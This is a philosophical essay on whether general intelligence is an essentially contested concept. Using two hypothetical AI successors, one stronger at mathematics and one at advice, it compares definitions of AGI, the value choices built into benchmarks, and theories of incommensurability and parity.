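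One reason to doubt that the human mind is an exemplar in Gallie's sense is that a definition of general intelligence can use people as a yardstick without treating human thought as the right way to think. For example, a definition might set the pass mark at the median person's performance on a list of tasks. The Legg-Hutter score doesn't even use people as a yardstick, and a person's score could be mediocre.

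A defender of the exemplar can reply that somebody has to choose the tasks, and that most lists consist of things people do with their minds. This seems right for most tests in use, and it gives human thought a great deal of influence over what researchers measure. But Gallie required every party to acknowledge the exemplar's authority, and people who accept the Legg-Hutter score can agree that human beings are intelligent without treating them as the standard for intelligence. As long as these people take part in the dispute, general intelligence doesn't meet the condition as Gallie worded it, though it may well meet it among people who take human thought as their model.

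### What happens when systems exceed people

Gallie's theory allows the exemplar to keep its place, even for them, once systems are better than people at everything people do. He expected teams to advance the exemplar's way of playing as well as preserve it, and a team may bowl far faster than the original players did. Similarly, the French revolutionaries refused women the vote, but people who think democracy requires votes for women can still trace their ideals to 1789.

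The exemplar is also still useful when it can't be used to rank two superhuman systems. Suppose C is vastly better than any person at mathematics and slightly better at giving advice, while D is the reverse. Supporters of each can claim that their system has carried forward the best of human thought. Gallie held that no general principle could decide between two teams that had each developed a different excellence of the exemplar. He needed the exemplar only to show that the two sides were arguing about the same thing.

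The human mind becomes a less useful point of comparison as systems become stranger. A system that can keep a whole library in mind has more memory, which people already have to some degree. Another system might excel at finding regularities in environments that no human would recognise as posing a problem. This ability would raise its Legg-Hutter score. Some people might call it a great advance in intelligence, and others might call it an impressive ability of some other kind. Comparing the system with the human mind wouldn't help them resolve this disagreement, because human thought has no corresponding feature.

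Judging the contest would become harder too. In Gallie's example, floating supporters change sides because they watch a team play and recognise something they already valued. If A produces a proof that no mathematician can follow, a computer may still be able to check it. No comparable check exists for advice whose reasons nobody can follow, and people might have to wait years to learn whether it was good. More people might then side with A because they can verify its successes, but this wouldn't show that mathematics is the more important part of intelligence.

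A self-improving system could also acquire a new exemplar. Gallie allowed a succession of teams to serve as an exemplar, and after fifty generations engineers might compare each new system with its ancestors instead of with people. But if the process chose A over B in the first round, all the later ancestors descend from A. B's supporters never accepted that choice, so they have no reason to accept the authority of A's lineage and can still appeal to the human mind as the exemplar.

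Van der Burg thinks the theory should do without exemplars. He mentions Waldron's suggestion that a contested concept can be unified by a common problem to which people give different answers. This suits a research loop well, because its builders share the problem of deciding which successor to keep. They would share it even if every candidate were far beyond human ability. A common problem shows that the dispute is about something, but it doesn't guarantee a common concept, as Pennanen (2021) points out in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a long study of Gallie's theory and its critics.

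### Progress through competition

Gallie's last condition is that it must be plausible that competition between rival uses lets people develop the exemplar's achievement as well as circumstances permit. He thought the fast team would hardly have become so good without trying to win over people who admired accurate bowling. He offered this as a possibility that the facts might rule out. The players might instead ruin themselves by neglecting their proper business, or the rivalry might split the population into savage political factions.

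Competition between supporters of A and B could plausibly improve research on intelligence. A's supporters would have to show people who care about advice that skill at mathematics helps with other things, and B's supporters would have to find better tests of advice. But the competition can continue only if both systems are kept. A loop that keeps one successor and deletes the other ends the competition after one round, while a loop that keeps an archive of past versions can develop both.

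It is much harder to say whether the competition leads to the best possible development. Finding out would require comparing the intelligence of the systems it produced with that of the systems that would have existed without it. If A's descendants came from one history and B's from the other, the original dispute would return. The condition can therefore help explain why the argument continues, but nobody can confirm that intelligence meets it without first taking a side.

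### Does the exemplar contain the correct answer?

The philosopher Ernest Gellner made the best-known attack on the exemplar. According to Pennanen, Gellner complained that Gallie wrote as if an uncontested and fully determinate version of each concept lay hidden "in some Platonic heaven". If there is an original that everyone accepts, the correct use of the concept is presumably whatever matches it, and the dispute isn't endless. Gellner added that how a concept works now doesn't depend on its history. People may believe in a single origin as part of using a concept, but the concept works the same way even if that belief is false.

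Gallie has a fair reply to the charge that he hid a correct answer in the exemplar. He described the exemplar's own play as complex, open and describable in different ways, so the teams can agree that it played superbly while disagreeing about what made it superb. The point about history is also less damaging than it looks, because the political philosopher John Gray, another critic, conceded that one can study a concept's history to learn where a dispute came from without expecting the history to settle it.

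Gellner's further argument is harder to answer. He said that exemplars don't supply an ideal, because people need the ideal to pick them out. For example, human minds forget names, get bored and believe rumours, and nobody thinks that a system would become more intelligent by copying these features. To set them aside, one must already have some idea of what intelligence is. If A's supporters and B's supporters have different ideas of it, they can both point to the human mind and mean different things by it.

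### One concept or several?

The philosopher Mark Criley, whom Pennanen also discusses, makes this worry precise by pointing out that the same exemplar can serve for any number of concepts. A team that bowls with speed, accuracy and swerve is an example of good fast bowling, good accurate bowling and good swerve bowling, as well as of good bowling in general. So even if everyone accepted the human mind as an authoritative example of intelligence, they might still have different concepts of intelligence.

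We can test for confusion by removing the disputed word. Suppose A's and B's supporters say "theorem ability" and "people ability" instead of "intelligence". A proof-checking firm and a debt-advice service would then have nothing to argue about. But if the two sides have to choose one successor for everyone, they will still argue about which ability matters more. Their dispute was real, but it may have been about values all along and had little to do with the concept of intelligence.

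Either result is a problem for a neutral measure of general intelligence. If the remaining dispute is about values, anyone who chooses a weighting takes a side. If there are two concepts, researchers might be able to measure each neutrally, but neither measurement would show whether A or B is more intelligent in general.

Many philosophers have tried to keep a single concept by distinguishing it from its conceptions, which are more detailed interpretations. John Rawls introduced the distinction and Ronald Dworkin popularized it. For intelligence, the concept might be Legg and Hutter's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Supporters of A and B could both accept this concept but have different conceptions of it because they weight the environments differently.

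Christine Swanton, a moral philosopher, posed a dilemma for this approach. If people can agree on the core of the concept, there must be some way to settle what the core is, and one would expect it to settle the rest as well. If they can't agree on the core, there isn't one, and the claim that they share a concept loses its support. In the case of intelligence, part of this dilemma can be answered. People may be able to agree on "a wide range of environments" because the phrase doesn't say how much weight each environment gets. If so, the way they reached agreement can't also settle the weights.

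The other half of the dilemma is more troublesome, because some researchers reject even the vague phrase. François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a system that achieves many goals only because of an enormous amount of training might not count as very intelligent. Pennanen objects instead that if everyone agrees on the core and argues only about the details, the dispute isn't deep enough for the concept to be essentially contested.

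### Contested and essentially contested

Writers often use Gallie's term much more loosely than he did. Waldron found that it had come to mean little more than "very hotly contested, with no resolution in sight". But a dispute may be heated for reasons unrelated to the concept. Aguilera Briones notes that the definition of AGI can affect company valuations and regulation, and people might argue fiercely over these even if the concept were perfectly clear.

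Van der Burg gives a simple example of a concept that people contest only by accident. One person calls a flower orange and another calls it yellow. If they ask five other people and all five give the same answer, whoever disagrees with the five should accept that they were mistaken. Asking five people could not settle the dispute about A and B unless both sides had agreed in advance to accept the vote. Even then, the outvoted side would have no reason to think it had been mistaken about intelligence.

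Calling a concept essentially contested is partly a prediction, because no one can observe that a dispute will last forever. Pennanen finds that none of Gallie's conditions, alone or in any clear combination, guarantees that it will. Most commentators accept the first four conditions, which describe the concept, and argue about the last three, which describe the circumstances in which people use it. The legal philosopher Pritam Baruah objected that the list helps us recognise such disputes but does not explain why they happen. For instance, two people may use a complex and appraisive concept but still appraise everything alike.

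Pennanen concludes that no concept is essentially contested because of its structure alone. Disputes arise when people offer a concept as part of the solution to an important human problem and try to persuade others to use it their way. They may even be using different concepts, which an observer can group together because they are rival answers to the same problem. This view gives up Gallie's claim that the disputants share a concept, but it keeps the more useful part of his theory. It also means that whether a concept is contested has to be judged case by case. An engineer who needs a proof checker can call A more intelligent and mean only that it is better at proofs. A laboratory that publicly presents A as the more intelligent system is asking other people to accept its view of what matters.

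### Disagreement without relativism

If general intelligence is essentially contested, more evidence about what A and B can do will not by itself end the dispute about them. Aguilera Briones gives the example of a research team that claimed in 2023 to have seen "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. People largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence, so more tests of the model would not by themselves have settled the dispute.

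Evidence can still give people good reason to change their minds. Gallie described a floating supporter who slightly prefers one team until a rival's performance shows her more clearly what she had always admired in the exemplar. Suppose someone slightly prefers B because she values understanding people, but then sees A work out what a mathematician needed to know from his muddled question. Given what she already valued, she can reasonably switch to A. B's firmest supporters will not switch, but they can see the force of her reason and may want B to learn to do the same.

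Gallie hoped that people who recognised a concept as essentially contested would argue better, because they would treat their rivals as a lasting source of useful criticism. He also considered that people who gave up hope of converting their opponents might try to get rid of them instead. In a research loop this would be easy, since whoever controls the evaluator can keep system A and delete system B without persuading anyone. That would make A the effective champion, but it would not settle which system is better.

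Some standards would still be worse than others. Van der Burg reads Gallie as a pluralist, who thinks several conceptions can be reasonable, rather than as a relativist. A's supporters and B's supporters would both reject any standard that ranked the parent above the two successors that dominate it, that gave a system credit for memorising the answers to a test, or whose result changed when somebody split the mathematics test in two. They can reject all of these standards and still disagree about whether to keep A or B.

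## The value choices inside definitions of general intelligence

Gallie's theory explains how an argument about intelligence could go on forever, but not what divides the people who write competing definitions of AGI. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that these people disagree because they hold different values. If so, engineers who adopt one of these definitions as the standard for a research loop also adopt its authors' view of what matters, perhaps without noticing.

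### Intelligence as a thick concept

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues start from the idea that "intelligent" is a thick concept, one that describes and evaluates at once. "Cruel" is another example. Someone who calls a prison guard cruel reports that he makes people suffer and condemns him for it. Similarly, someone who calls a person intelligent describes certain behaviour, such as solving problems, and gives the person credit for it. Anyone who defines intelligence, or designs a test for it, therefore has to decide which behaviour deserves credit, and people with different values will decide differently.

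The argument that definitions of intelligence contain value choices grew out of work on IQ tests. Many scholars of human intelligence had long accepted that the standards these tests set for describing, evaluating and comparing performance reflect values. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022) compared IQ tests with machine learning benchmarks, which also set such standards. They concluded that a value-neutral benchmark is neither possible nor desirable, and that designers should document the values behind their choices. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), the cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan said that schoolchildren now learn programming and calculus, which were out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, but that this doesn't make them more intelligent than their ancestors, who gave priority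 to skills such as growing food. Which group did better on a test would depend on whether it covered calculus or farming.

AGI also raises the question of which technologies are worth building. *Unsocial Intelligence* gives the example of the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who claimed that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They admitted that the models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. They must therefore have thought these abilities less important than translation or writing code, but they didn't explain why. Other researchers consider arithmetic and logic essential.

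Even Legg and Hutter's one-line definition involves a value choice. It defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which excludes the ability to work out which goals are worth having. Suppose a man asks how to hide his debts from his wife. One system finds him a clever way to do it, and another persuades him to talk to her. People who find the second response more intelligent have a broader idea of intelligence than Legg and Hutter's, and they might see more intelligence in B.

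*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), a later position paper, cites universal intelligence as an example of "presuming value-neutrality", which means treating a goal as purely technical when it depends on political, social or ethical judgments. The paper also warns of an "illusion of consensus", in which researchers all say "AGI" and wrongly suppose that they share a goal. It recommends pursuing many specific goals instead. It also calls for researchers to state their values openly, so that other people can dispute them, rather than try to remove values from science.

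### Performance on tasks

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one of the best-known definitions in 2023. They grade a system by how well it performs, from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman", and separately by the range of tasks it can handle. The grades depend only on results, not on how the system produces them. An emerging AGI is at least as good as an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Scientific American pointed out that the proposal doesn't specify which tasks to use or how many a system must handle to count as general.

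Whether A or B counts as an expert could depend on which tasks are on the list. Suppose a system is an expert if it scores at least 80 on most of ten tasks. If six tasks resemble the mathematics test and four resemble the advice test, only A is an expert. If those numbers are reversed, only B is. Morris and colleagues wanted to include tasks that people value for more than economic reasons, even if these are harder to measure. Including them would probably help B.

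They left out physical tasks without explaining why. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find this odd, because physical tasks seem no harder to test, and they regard putting the mental above the physical as a value choice. That may be so, but researchers could also leave them out to keep their subject manageable.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition reflects a choice to count work that people pay for, so it includes a counsellor comforting a stranger for a fee but not a friend saying the same things for free.

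B might still gain from this definition, since far more people earn a living advising others than proving theorems. But that depends on whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. If a few mathematicians at a trading firm earn as much as a hundred debt advisers, counting wages would help A.

The best defence of the definition is that AGI matters because of what it will do to work. That is a good reason to use it for forecasting unemployment, and people who value unpaid work more highly can use the same forecast. But Aguilera Briones objects that economic value is not a cognitive property. A firm may replace a worker with a system because the system is cheap, even if it doesn't match the worker's abilities.

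### Matching a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". It divides intelligence into ten broad abilities using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists developed from test results. It adapts tests designed for people and gives each ability 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The models did well where knowledge was enough and very badly at storing long-term memories.

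Hendrycks and colleagues gave their ten abilities equal weights "to prioritize breadth". This makes storing memories as important as mathematics, which a mathematician and a nurse might both dispute for different reasons. If mathematics is scored from 0 to 100, A's gain of 30 points adds 3 points to its total. B improved at giving advice, which isn't one of the ten abilities but draws on several, so its total would rise by more or less than A's depending on how much of its progress showed up in tests of knowledge, language and reasoning.

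Using a well-educated adult as the benchmark is also a choice. If such a person would score 60 on both of our tests, then the parent, A and B all already match her, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either successor. Definitions of AGI generally set a threshold, but a loop that has passed it still has to rank possible successors.

### Efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, thinks that measuring performance is a mistake. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills on tasks nobody prepared it for. On this view, A's and B's scores show little about which is more intelligent. If A needed ten million proofs to reach 90 in mathematics and B needed a hundred conversations to reach 90 in advice, B looks like the better learner, but if the numbers were reversed, A would.

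The newest of these benchmarks, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, figure out how the game works, choose a goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve every game, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it.

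AI systems have improved quickly at these games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives May 2026 scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in a set-up that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. In that second set-up, at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

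The gap between the two scores raises the question of what counts as part of the system. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the higher score to the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. But we could also count the harness as part of the system, as we count memory as part of a person. ARC Prize now reports both scores because the standard set-up compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the other shows how well a model does with the features its provider built for it.

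Someone also has to choose which resource a system should use efficiently. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, but ARC Prize's leaderboard notes use the broader standard of solving problems "with minimal resources", and a system can use less of one resource by using more of another. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, and it estimates that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity. A hospital that tests treatments on patients would want a system that learns from few trials, whatever the computing costs. A school with little money might prefer a system that learns slowly but is cheap to run.

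In practice the games may favour A, because they have fixed rules and definite goals, like mathematics and unlike most requests for advice. Critics made a broader complaint about the first version of ARC-AGI, which used coloured-grid puzzles. The computer scientist Ben Recht called it "so specific and weird" in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025). The newer games test more than the grids did, but doing well at them is still only indirect evidence that a system can learn anything a person can.

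### One claim under several definitions

Aguilera Briones took the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against rival definitions. The claim could hold only under a loose performance definition, which requires only beating people at some accepted set of tasks. Morris and colleagues treat breadth as a separate requirement, and the systems ranked as "emerging" on their scale, below "competent". The claim failed under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, even though that definition also refers to a well-educated adult, because a system can outperform such an adult on many tasks and still have a far worse memory. It also failed under Chollet's definition, since the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24% of a set of puzzles that people find easy. The claim could not be judged under OpenAI's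 definition without evidence about how much human work AI could replace.

This result rests on evidence from 2024 and 2025. Aguilera Briones alone chose and scored the definitions, and other scorers might disagree. The puzzle result is also badly out of date after Astra, and Chollet has brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). But ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

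How AI rates under the other definitions is less clear. Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that the 2025 update of Morris and colleagues' paper still rated AI as "emerging", but that was before Astra. The website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition gives scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 but not for any 2026 model. On economically valuable work, the news site EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks.

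People have given verdicts anyway. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch of Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era", though Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, rightly distinguishes this from saying that anyone had measured AGI and Astra had passed. The consultancy Forrester did say that AGI had arrived, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Its first stage of AGI requires only that a system be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, which leaves out most of what "general" usually means. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, called Astra's success on ARC-AGI impressive but not proof of AGI, and he expected Astra to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

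### Do reasonable standards agree?

Before Astra's launch, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen had argued in *Nature* (2026) that AGI exists "by reasonable standards". They started from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can ...". According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary but think clear cases don't need one. For example, people clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't. We judge other people's intelligence by their conversation and their success at solving problems, and Chen and colleagues say current models have passed harder tests than we usually set for a person.

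A vague or contested concept can still have clear cases. If a system can do almost everything a person can, it will count as generally intelligent under a wide range of weightings of abilities, so nobody has to decide which weighting is correct.

Philosophers who commented on Daily Nous questioned some of the choices in Chen and colleagues' argument. Daniel Story pointed out that they define AGI by what humans can do but dismiss the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans, although some human cognitive tasks involve movement. Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by output alone. An enormous table that listed a good answer to every possible question would give the right output without being intelligent, so he thinks it matters how a system produces its answers.

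Chen and colleagues also reject the central idea of Chollet's definition. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took one. They are right about chess skill, but Chollet could agree and still call the faster learner more intelligent. No further fact about the players would show whether Chollet or Chen and colleagues are using the word "intelligent" correctly.

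Whether or not the *Nature* argument succeeds, it doesn't help a research loop choose between A and B, because both could have general intelligence by every reasonable standard. Similarly, two people can both be clearly tall when nobody knows which is taller. Measuring the two people would settle the question, but we already know the scores of A and B, and they don't settle which is the better general intelligence.

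### Separating description from evaluation

Some philosophers, including R. M. Hare, have held that a thick concept consists of a description and an attitude that we can separate. "Cruel" might mean "willingly causes suffering", together with disapproval. Others, including John McDowell, doubt that we can separate the description from the attitude. Surgeons also willingly cause some suffering, and a person who didn't understand why we condemn cruelty might not know why surgeons aren't cruel.

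Description and value judgment look easier to separate in "intelligence" than in "cruelty", because researchers can replace the word "intelligence" with a set of test scores. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call such accounts deflationary. Morris and colleagues, for example, said they wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that the best language for one of these purposes may not be the best for another. Choosing good standards for assessing risk requires first deciding which risks matter most.

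That reply is a good objection to a scale meant to serve every purpose, but it doesn't show that neutral description is impossible. "A scored 90 in mathematics" is a neutral statement. Researchers could also agree to use "intelligence" for the Legg-Hutter score on a named reference machine, and people could accept statements about that score whatever their values. But a process that repeatedly keeps the higher-scoring system also assumes that a higher score is better. If researchers have removed all evaluation from their definition, they can't derive that assumption from the definition alone.

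### When nearly everyone shares a value

A definition can depend on values without being partisan. Health is another of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' examples of a thick concept, but hardly anyone objects when a doctor says curing a patient's pneumonia made her healthier. Similarly, few people would deny that A and B are both improvements on their parent, even though "improvement" expresses a value.

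Blili-Hamelin and colleagues sometimes move too quickly from saying that a choice involves values to saying that people can legitimately disagree about it, but they acknowledge that many of the choices they describe are differences of emphasis. They also suggest that a definition shouldn't settle whether machines need human-like processes to get human-like results, because that is a question for evidence.

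Shared values help much less when one good must be traded for another. Suppose one patient can walk but is always in pain, and another is comfortable but can't walk. Everyone agrees that pain and immobility are both bad, yet sensible people may disagree about which patient is healthier. Likewise, supporters of A and supporters of B can agree that proofs and advice are both valuable, but they disagree about how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Each of the four definitions leads to its own answer or to none.

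### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a lot of money depended on what counted as AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it some "pre-AGI" technologies, and Microsoft's commercial rights would end once AGI arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that such a contract needed something more concrete than the definition in OpenAI's charter. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 on a financial test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

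Under that test, mathematics and advice count only for the money they bring in. If B attracted more paying customers than A, it would be closer to AGI. B would also move closer if customers became willing to pay more for advice, even though B itself had not changed.

In October 2025 the companies replaced this arrangement with one in which an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft would have exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI, and the two companies would share revenue until the panel confirmed it. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. If these terms had still been in force when OpenAI launched Astra, a panel that used Forrester's definition could have ended the revenue sharing, while one that followed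 ARC Prize would probably have let it continue.

By then the terms had changed again. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that it has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and that OpenAI will pay it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that it was gone. Aguilera Briones notes that the companies didn't explain why. They no longer have to agree about what AGI is, because the contract now depends on dates and a payment limit. A research loop can't avoid the question this way, because a date can't determine whether it should keep A or B.

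## When neither of two systems is better

Someone who knows exactly what systems A and B can do, and has thought hard about what matters, may still be unable to say which is better. They may need to think longer, or the two systems may be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good either.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz shaped the modern discussion of this idea in his 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom*. His example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells, is a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinetist. Neither career seems better, and they don't seem equally good. The lack of a common unit, which the word "incommensurable" suggests is the problem, doesn't by itself prevent a choice. In *Reason and Justice* (2016), the economist Amartya Sen remarks that a person who loves bananas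 and hates apples can easily choose between them, although no unit measures both.

### The small-improvement argument

Raz proposed a test by which two valuable options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and there is, or could be, a third option that is better than one of them but not better than the other. In the 2022 philosophy collection *Value Incommensurability*, Andersson and Herlitz call the argument based on this test the most influential argument for incommensurability.

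To apply it, suppose engineers improve A slightly. The new version, A+, scores 91 in mathematics and still scores 60 in advice. B still scores 60 in mathematics and 90 in advice.

1. A is not a better general intelligence than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B.
5. So A and B are not equally good, and neither is better.

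Step 4 describes how equality normally works. If two people are the same height, anyone taller than one is also taller than the other. Step 2 is safe because A+ dominates A. The doubtful steps are 1 and 3, and anyone who believes in a single exact weighting has to reject one of them. If mathematics counts for exactly half, A and B both score 75, but A+ scores 75.5, so it beats B. The argument will persuade only people who find it incredible that one extra point in mathematics could settle a choice that two differences of 30 points did not.

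### Could the gap be ignorance?

Some philosophers think that in every such case one option is better or the two are equal, and that we can't tell which. We know all the scores of A+ and B, so the missing fact would have to be the true weight of mathematics. We would need that weight to at least two decimal places, because A+ is better when it is 0.50 and B is better when it is 0.49. It is hard to imagine what could make one of these numbers the true one.

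In *The Possibility of Parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) gives examples in which people find neither of two things better, and ignorance seems an unlikely explanation. You taste a sharp coffee and a fragrant tea and find that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would be better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. You are the authority on what tastes better to you, so there seems to be nothing left to find out. Nobody has that authority over which system is more intelligent, so another of her examples is more relevant. A hiring committee studies everything two philosophers have written, takes advice from around the world, and concludes that neither has shown more talent. Chang says its members have positive evidence for this conclusion, and that anyone who thinks they are mistaken should explain why careful people so often make the same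 mistake.

She also has a version of the argument that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of a particular pair. It uses a series of systems that all score 90 in mathematics, with advice scores rising from 0 to 90. Nearly everyone would say that the lowest is worse than B, and the highest dominates B. She assumes that one point of advice never turns a system that is worse than B into one that is better. Some system in the series must then be neither better nor worse than B. It can't be equal to B either. If it were, half a point more of advice would make it better than B and half a point less would make it worse, so one point would turn a worse system into a better one, which contradicts the assumption.

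That assumption is very plausible, but it resembles the claim that removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap. Repeating that claim leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap. Chang replies that her assumption doesn't lead to absurdity this way, because it allows many added points to make a system better than B. But she accepts that someone could still say the boundary between "worse" and "better" is vague.

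### Parity

Most philosophers have assumed that if two things are comparable, the first is better than, worse than or equal to the second. Chang thinks there is a fourth possibility, which she calls being on a par. Two things on a par differ in value, but the difference doesn't favour either.

Chang supposes that Mozart and Michelangelo were not equally creative and that neither was more creative than the other. She then imagines a terrible sculptor, Talentlessi, who is comparable with Mozart because he is clearly less creative. A long series of tiny improvements, each in a single respect, would turn a sculptor like Talentlessi into one like Michelangelo. Chang finds it hard to believe that one tiny improvement could make a sculptor who was comparable with Mozart incomparable with him. If she is right, Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too, even though he is not more creative, less creative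 or equally creative.

She accepts that this reasoning fails where the only standard is a rule like dominance, because a single point can then determine whether two systems are ranked at all. A system that scores 89 in mathematics and 90 in advice doesn't dominate A, but it would with one more point in mathematics. Her argument applies only when people can balance one strength against another. They can do this with mathematics and advice, at least in extreme cases. Almost anyone would judge a system that scored 61 in mathematics and 0 in advice to be worse than B, although B doesn't dominate it.

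Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument depends on the vagueness of "comparable", as the argument about heaps depends on the vagueness of "heap". Chang had anticipated this objection and suggested that things are either comparable or not, with no degrees in between, but she wasn't sure that her reply was decisive. The case for a fourth relation is therefore weaker than the case that the usual three sometimes don't hold.

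### Vagueness

The philosopher John Broome thinks incommensurability is just vagueness. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, he compares a reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. The pure red is definitely redder than the orange, and the bluish purple definitely isn't. Some colours in between are borderline, and studying them further wouldn't tell us whether they are redder. Broome thinks "better" has borderline cases of the same kind.

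He uses a standard theory of vagueness, in which a vague word has many permissible precise versions, called sharpenings. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. If each reasonable weight for mathematics is a sharpening of "more intelligent in general", then "A+ is better than A" is definitely true. "A+ is better than B" is true on some sharpenings and false on others, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false. Step 3 of the small-improvement argument is therefore not definitely true, and the conclusion doesn't follow. It is still definitely true that either one of A+ and B is better or they are equal, even though no one can say which.

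Broome once used what he called the collapsing principle to argue that vagueness leaves no room for parity at all. The principle says that if A is definitely not better than B, but B is not definitely not better than A, then B is definitely better than A. Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* offers a counterexample. In Broome's retelling, Elson likes to spend his holidays in large countries and doesn't otherwise care about size. Ireland definitely isn't large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland definitely isn't a better destination than France, while France might be better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is definitely better. But France could be definitely better only if it were definitely large, which it isn't.

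Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions, but he still thinks vagueness is the best explanation. Elson agrees, and defends this view without the principle in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*. Rabinowicz's *Incommensurability and vagueness* (2009) describes a formal model that allows both vagueness and several kinds of incommensurability. So parity could exist even if "better" is vague, as it surely is.

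Chang's main reply to Broome is that we can settle a borderline case by decree. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can agree to call him bald, and that ends the matter. But if someone torn between banking and interior design declares banking the better career, the question is as open as before. The same seems true of A and B. A laboratory can announce that mathematics will count for 0.6, but people who care more about advice won't think that answers their question. This is good evidence that the dispute is about more than a loosely defined word. It is weaker evidence for parity, since many of these people think B is better than A, not on a par with it.

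### Sen's intersection method

People who disagree about the right weight, or who think there isn't one, can still agree about many comparisons. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, began with dominance, but he thought that it alone would leave too many pairs of living standards unranked, and that ranking more of them required judgments of relative importance. These judgments don't have to be exact. Under Sen's intersection method, one option counts as better only if it ranks higher under every reasonable weighting.

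Suppose everyone involved gives mathematics a weight between 0.3 and 0.7, with the rest going to advice.

| Weight of mathematics | A's total | A+'s total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 69.0 | 69.3 | 81.0 |
| 0.5 | 75.0 | 75.5 | 75.0 |
| 0.7 | 81.0 | 81.7 | 69.0 |

A+ scores higher than A at every value of *w* in the range, so it is better. A+ scores lower than B when *w* is 0.3 and higher when *w* is 0.7. Its total is 60 + 31*w* and B's is 90 − 30*w*, so they are equal when *w* is 30/61, or about 0.49. The method therefore doesn't rank A+ against B, and it doesn't rank A against B either.

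Ranking A and A+ requires comparing their totals at each weight. A's totals run from 69 to 81 and A+'s from 69.3 to 81.7, so checking only whether these intervals overlap would wrongly leave the two unranked. The appendix to *Parity, interval value, and choice* contains a related proof that representing values as intervals is incompatible with parity.

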